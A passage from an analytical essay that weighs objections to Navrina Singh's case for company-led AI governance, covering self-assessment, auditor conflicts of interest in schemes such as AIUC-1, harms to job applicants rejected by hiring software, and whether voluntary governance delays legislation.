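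The two statements are partly compatible, because the first describes her customers' reasons and the second is advice to senior executives. A compliance officer may pay for the software while the chief executive thinks mainly about rivals. But Singh also told Pioneers of AI that companies resist investing in governance because "There's no regulations". The absence of rules would matter less if the wish to compete were enough to make them buy. She thinks these companies are mistaken, and they may be, but their reason suggests that the law influences spending on governance more than her advice to executives implies.

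Regulated companies also tend to have larger risk departments and more experience of audits, so fear of fines may not be their only motive. Credo AI's sales records could help show whether customers buy mainly to comply or to compete. If compliance is the main reason, orders from European employers and banks should have slowed after the EU postponed its high-risk rules in May 2026, whereas orders driven by competition should have changed little.

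## Objections to governance led by companies and their vendors

One objection is that if governance pays as well as Singh says, companies shouldn't need much persuading to buy it. The same objection applies to industry-led governance in general, meaning AI oversight designed and run mainly by companies and their suppliers rather than by public authorities. Critics also object that this approach ignores some of the people AI harms, that it leaves companies checking themselves, and that their voluntary efforts can delay legislation.

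### Why companies don't fund what is supposed to pay

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI at companies, most of them based on interviews. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of staff and had to fit their tests into the product team's schedule. Managers resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. The review covers companies in general and doesn't discuss Navrina Singh. (The Singh it cites co-wrote a study of fairness software.)

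A company could profit from governance and still give it lower priority than its products. The review also found that more companies have had dedicated staff and routine fairness tests since 2023. But managers often saw governance as a cause of delay, which is odd if it speeds up launches, as Singh says. Executives, such as those in EY's survey, give a more positive account than practitioners do. Both accounts could be true, because a company can adopt a measure and then give nobody the time to carry it out.

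The review lists four ways staff can win managers' support for responsible AI: make the work easier, point to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want it, or cite existing and expected regulation. Singh uses all four, since her software is meant to save effort and help with compliance. Many practitioners said the profit argument was one of their main ways of persuading managers, but several studies warned that relying on it too much can turn responsible AI into branding. Some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others picked only the practices that suited their business. This is ethics washing, which means displaying ethical commitments for reputation without changing what is built or sold.

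Customer requests are a more specific reason to invest than a general promise of profit. In two of the studies, work on explaining how AI systems reach their results gained support once customers asked for it. This favours the part of Singh's argument about winning customers, provided the customers ask for evidence and not just a policy.

Singh has met the same resistance. She told Pioneers of AI that everyone raises a hand for innovation, but the hands go down when she asks who wants to do it responsibly, and "everyone disappears" when she asks who will be accountable. Some companies resist because no rules require governance, and others tell her governance doesn't apply to them. She thinks both groups misjudge their own interest.

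Singh is probably right about the companies that think governance doesn't apply to them, because many have employees who use AI without telling anyone. Other companies without governance could be wrong too, since a manager who skips a test saves money this year and may have left by the time the tool fails. But if well-governed companies clearly did better, their rivals would eventually copy them without a law. Governance has spread, but regulation has too, so it is hard to say how much of the spread is due to profit.

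### Harm that costs the company nothing

Suppose an employer's software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. She never learns that software was involved, so she can't sue over it, and she isn't a customer who could take her business elsewhere. The employer hires someone equally good and doesn't notice the mistake. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on someone outside the deal between the employer and the software vendor. The objection is standard in economics and isn't aimed at Singh in particular.

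Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 100 such applicants a year, and each loses $4,000 in pay while looking for another job, for a total of $400,000. Fixing the tool would cost the employer $50,000 a year. If leaving it alone carries a 1% chance each year of a lawsuit that costs $2 million, the expected cost is $20,000 a year, so the employer saves an average of $30,000 a year by not fixing it. Society as a whole loses less than $400,000 because other people got the jobs, but that matters little if the tool keeps rejecting women or older people.

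The fix is worth its cost once the chance of a lawsuit passes 2.5%. A law requiring the employer to tell applicants about the software, as Colorado's will, could raise the chance that far, because some applicants would ask questions. The business case for treating applicants fairly therefore depends partly on legislators, who decide what employers must tell applicants and whether applicants can sue.

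Singh wants these people to have a say in governance. She told Madrona that they should also take part in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and that companies should commit to preventing the harms it uncovers. But she leaves it to each company to invite them. Deng and colleagues found that companies had begun to involve users in testing, though mostly late and indirectly. The user of a hiring tool is the recruiter, so a company could consult its users carefully without hearing from any applicants.

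A better reply is that governance bought for other reasons can also protect outsiders. If a vendor tests its hiring software for bias to win a bank's contract, the bank's job applicants benefit without knowing it. This works as long as the bank cares about the same failures as the applicants, since a bank that mainly fears a data leak would pay for different tests.

Companies' disclosures suggest that they pay more attention to AI risks they face than to those they create. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts thought their sector was more vulnerable to it, but not if the experts held them most responsible for dealing with it. Discrimination was among the risks mentioned most, perhaps because companies can be sued for it.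 Companies may manage risks without mentioning them, so these results are only a rough guide to what they do.

### Companies that check themselves

Singh told Madrona that Credo AI is "an independent third party" that brings transparency. In the same interview she said many of her customers were "self-assessing" against rules they had written, and that some tested on their own data. An employer could therefore decide what counts as fair, choose the data, run the test and publish the result. Credo AI is a third party to the hiring tool, but it isn't independent in the way an auditor should be, because the employer pays it and can decide what to test.

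Deng and colleagues argue that outside evaluators aren't truly independent when a company pays them, because the company chooses what they assess and controls the terms. This can distort the result even if everyone is honest. An auditor who fails a client's tool may lose next year's contract to one who asks fewer questions. The client can also leave its riskiest system out of the audit, so the report can be accurate but omit the system that most needs review.

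Licensing auditors doesn't remove their conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises American proposals under which the government would license private organisations to certify the developers of the most advanced AI, but the developers would typically choose and pay their certifier. One of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act, went before the House of Representatives in July 2026. The article is about those developers and does not name Singh, but an employer that picks its own assessor creates the same conflict.

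The employer's reason for testing a hiring tool matters. Before buying the tool, the employer wants to know about any faults, so Credo AI's independence from the vendor is useful and the employer's money does little to bias the result. After buying it, the employer may need a report for a regulator or for applicants, and now hopes the result will be favorable. Singh's description of her company fits tests done before the purchase well, but it fits these later reports poorly.

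Some self-assessment is unavoidable. An outsider can't easily find every AI system in a large company, and the company's own staff may spot a fault months before an auditor arrives. Self-assessment becomes a problem when a company presents its own checks to outsiders as independent.

### Whether AIUC-1 makes the checks independent

On 22 September 2026 Credo AI announced that it was adding AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to its platform, which it described as "a stronger path to independent audit". The standard comes from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Fortune (2025), AIUC wants to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents and had raised $15 million by July 2025.

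Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes how a company gets certified. Schellman, an assessment firm, was the first auditor AIUC authorised. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps fix them. It then attacks the company's agent to see whether it will, for example, leak data or take actions it shouldn't. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. A Credo AI customer that went through this process would have much better evidence than a self-assessment, because outsiders would have tried to break its agent.

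The process has its own conflicts of interest. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, and the standard doesn't define "agent". Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, whose ratings became inflated before the 2008 financial crisis while the companies they rated paid them. He doesn't name Singh or Credo AI.

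AIUC's founders reply that if they certify a bad agent and insure it, they will have to pay for the damage. An ordinary auditor has no such reason to be strict. AI Frontiers calls for a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance, because insurers would then risk their own money on their assessments. But an insurer loses money only when someone makes a claim. If an agent wrongly rejects an applicant who never finds out, AIUC loses nothing, so its insurance business gives it little reason to look for that fault.

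AIUC also tests systems that it has helped to improve. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), argued in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. She was writing about AI developers in general and didn't apply this to AIUC, whose work she praised in the same article. Schellman stays out of the repairs and says that it only assesses. That makes the audit more independent, but AIUC still runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

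An outside body, the American accountants' professional association AICPA, is now involved as well. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that it announced a joint certification with AIUC in October 2026. The certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the audit that Singh has held up as a model for AI. The Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. But Zeltser warns that audit firms competing for repeat business have damaged SOC 2's credibility by promising "fast and easy" audits.

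Credo AI's announcement partly answers the objection. It gives customers a way to have an outside auditor test their agents, but the testing is optional, and customers choose and pay the auditor. When customers use the platform only to assess themselves, the assessments are no more independent than before.

### Whether voluntary governance delays law

One objection to industry-led governance in general is that a government may decide it doesn't need to legislate when it sees companies writing AI policies and collecting certificates. Companies that dislike regulation have good reason to encourage this. Singh agrees with much of the objection. She told Pioneers of AI that "voluntary commitments don't work" and that big technology companies in particular should be held to rules. In 2023 she told Madrona that some of them were lobbying to keep generative AI out of one of the EU AI Act's categories.

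Recent evidence mostly supports her. In September 2026, some of the largest AI companies backed a White House accord that calls for outside assessment of their safeguards. Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent, so two developers could both comply with very different levels of rigour. Desai's company, Schellman, sells such assessments and would probably benefit from a stricter definition. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk.

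Singh was working on this problem in 2023, when she told Madrona about an effort to have public companies report on responsible AI in their financial disclosures, as they do on carbon. Compulsory carbon reporting seems to have changed companies' behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study that found British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report. AI is harder to measure than carbon, so a reporting rule might achieve less.

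On Pioneers of AI, Singh proposed two ways to make better rules. One is public-private partnership, in which companies tell policymakers which guardrails are realistic and then help put them into practice. The other is "adaptive policymaking", in which regulators test a rule in a limited trial, or sandbox, and revise it if it works badly. She thinks regulators should be allowed to get things wrong at first, as software companies are, and said she was testing the idea with state and local governments. Deng and colleagues also want rules that regulators can revise, and cite the EU AI Act's updatable annexes as an example.

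Singh's position differs from the one critics attack because she wants binding rules as well as voluntary governance. She doesn't stand to gain commercially from delay either, since new laws give companies a reason to buy her software. But she may have a commercial reason to prefer some kinds of law over others. Credo AI would gain work from a law that requires tests and records, but not from a ban on software that ranks job applicants, because there would be no such software to test.

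Her proposals could still cause delays. Companies that advise on which guardrails are realistic may leave out the ones that would cost them most. If they expect a rule to change, they may also wait for the next version before spending money. The comparison with software is limited too, because updating a faulty tool won't give a job to someone it rejected during the trial. A sandbox with a firm end date and the involvement of applicants' representatives would avoid some of these problems. Singh didn't say on the podcast whether hers would have either.

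Her sales argument could also help opponents of regulation, though she isn't one of them. If governance is a competitive advantage, a legislator may wonder why anyone needs to require it. But the review by Deng and colleagues suggests that companies often write policies and hire staff because they expect a law, even before anyone enforces it. If voluntary governance persuaded legislators to drop the law, companies would lose one of their main reasons for governing themselves.

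But a law doesn't guarantee that companies will change what they do. Deng and colleagues describe legal research showing that companies set up procedures that courts accept as proof of good faith, while their underlying practices stay the same. Singh's complaint about the "checkbox" approach is fair here, because an employer can obey a badly designed law and keep using a bad tool.

### Whether checks can survive competition

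Emre Kazim explains why companies might accept some kinds of governance more readily than others. In *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026), a guest column for SiliconANGLE, he argues that verification fits a market that rewards speed much better than restraint does, because verification only requires a company to show more of what it is doing, while restraint requires it to do less. He is responding not to Singh but to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants AI developers to slow down the most advanced work. Kazim has an interest in this conclusion because he co-founded Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software.

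The distinction helps Singh's case. A hiring-software vendor can keep selling while it pays for an audit, so it has less to fear from rivals than if it had agreed to stop. But if the audit finds that the tool is biased, the vendor has to repair or withdraw it, and may lose sales to a rival that never audited its own. Verification then requires restraint, which Kazim expects competition to undermine. A company that would never withdraw a tool, whatever the audit found, gets little from the audit except a document to show customers.

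Kazim's main example is SALT I, the arms control agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Neither side trusted the other's word, so each watched the other with its own satellites. The Soviet Union did not choose or pay for the American satellites watching it, whereas a company seeking an AIUC-1 certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit.
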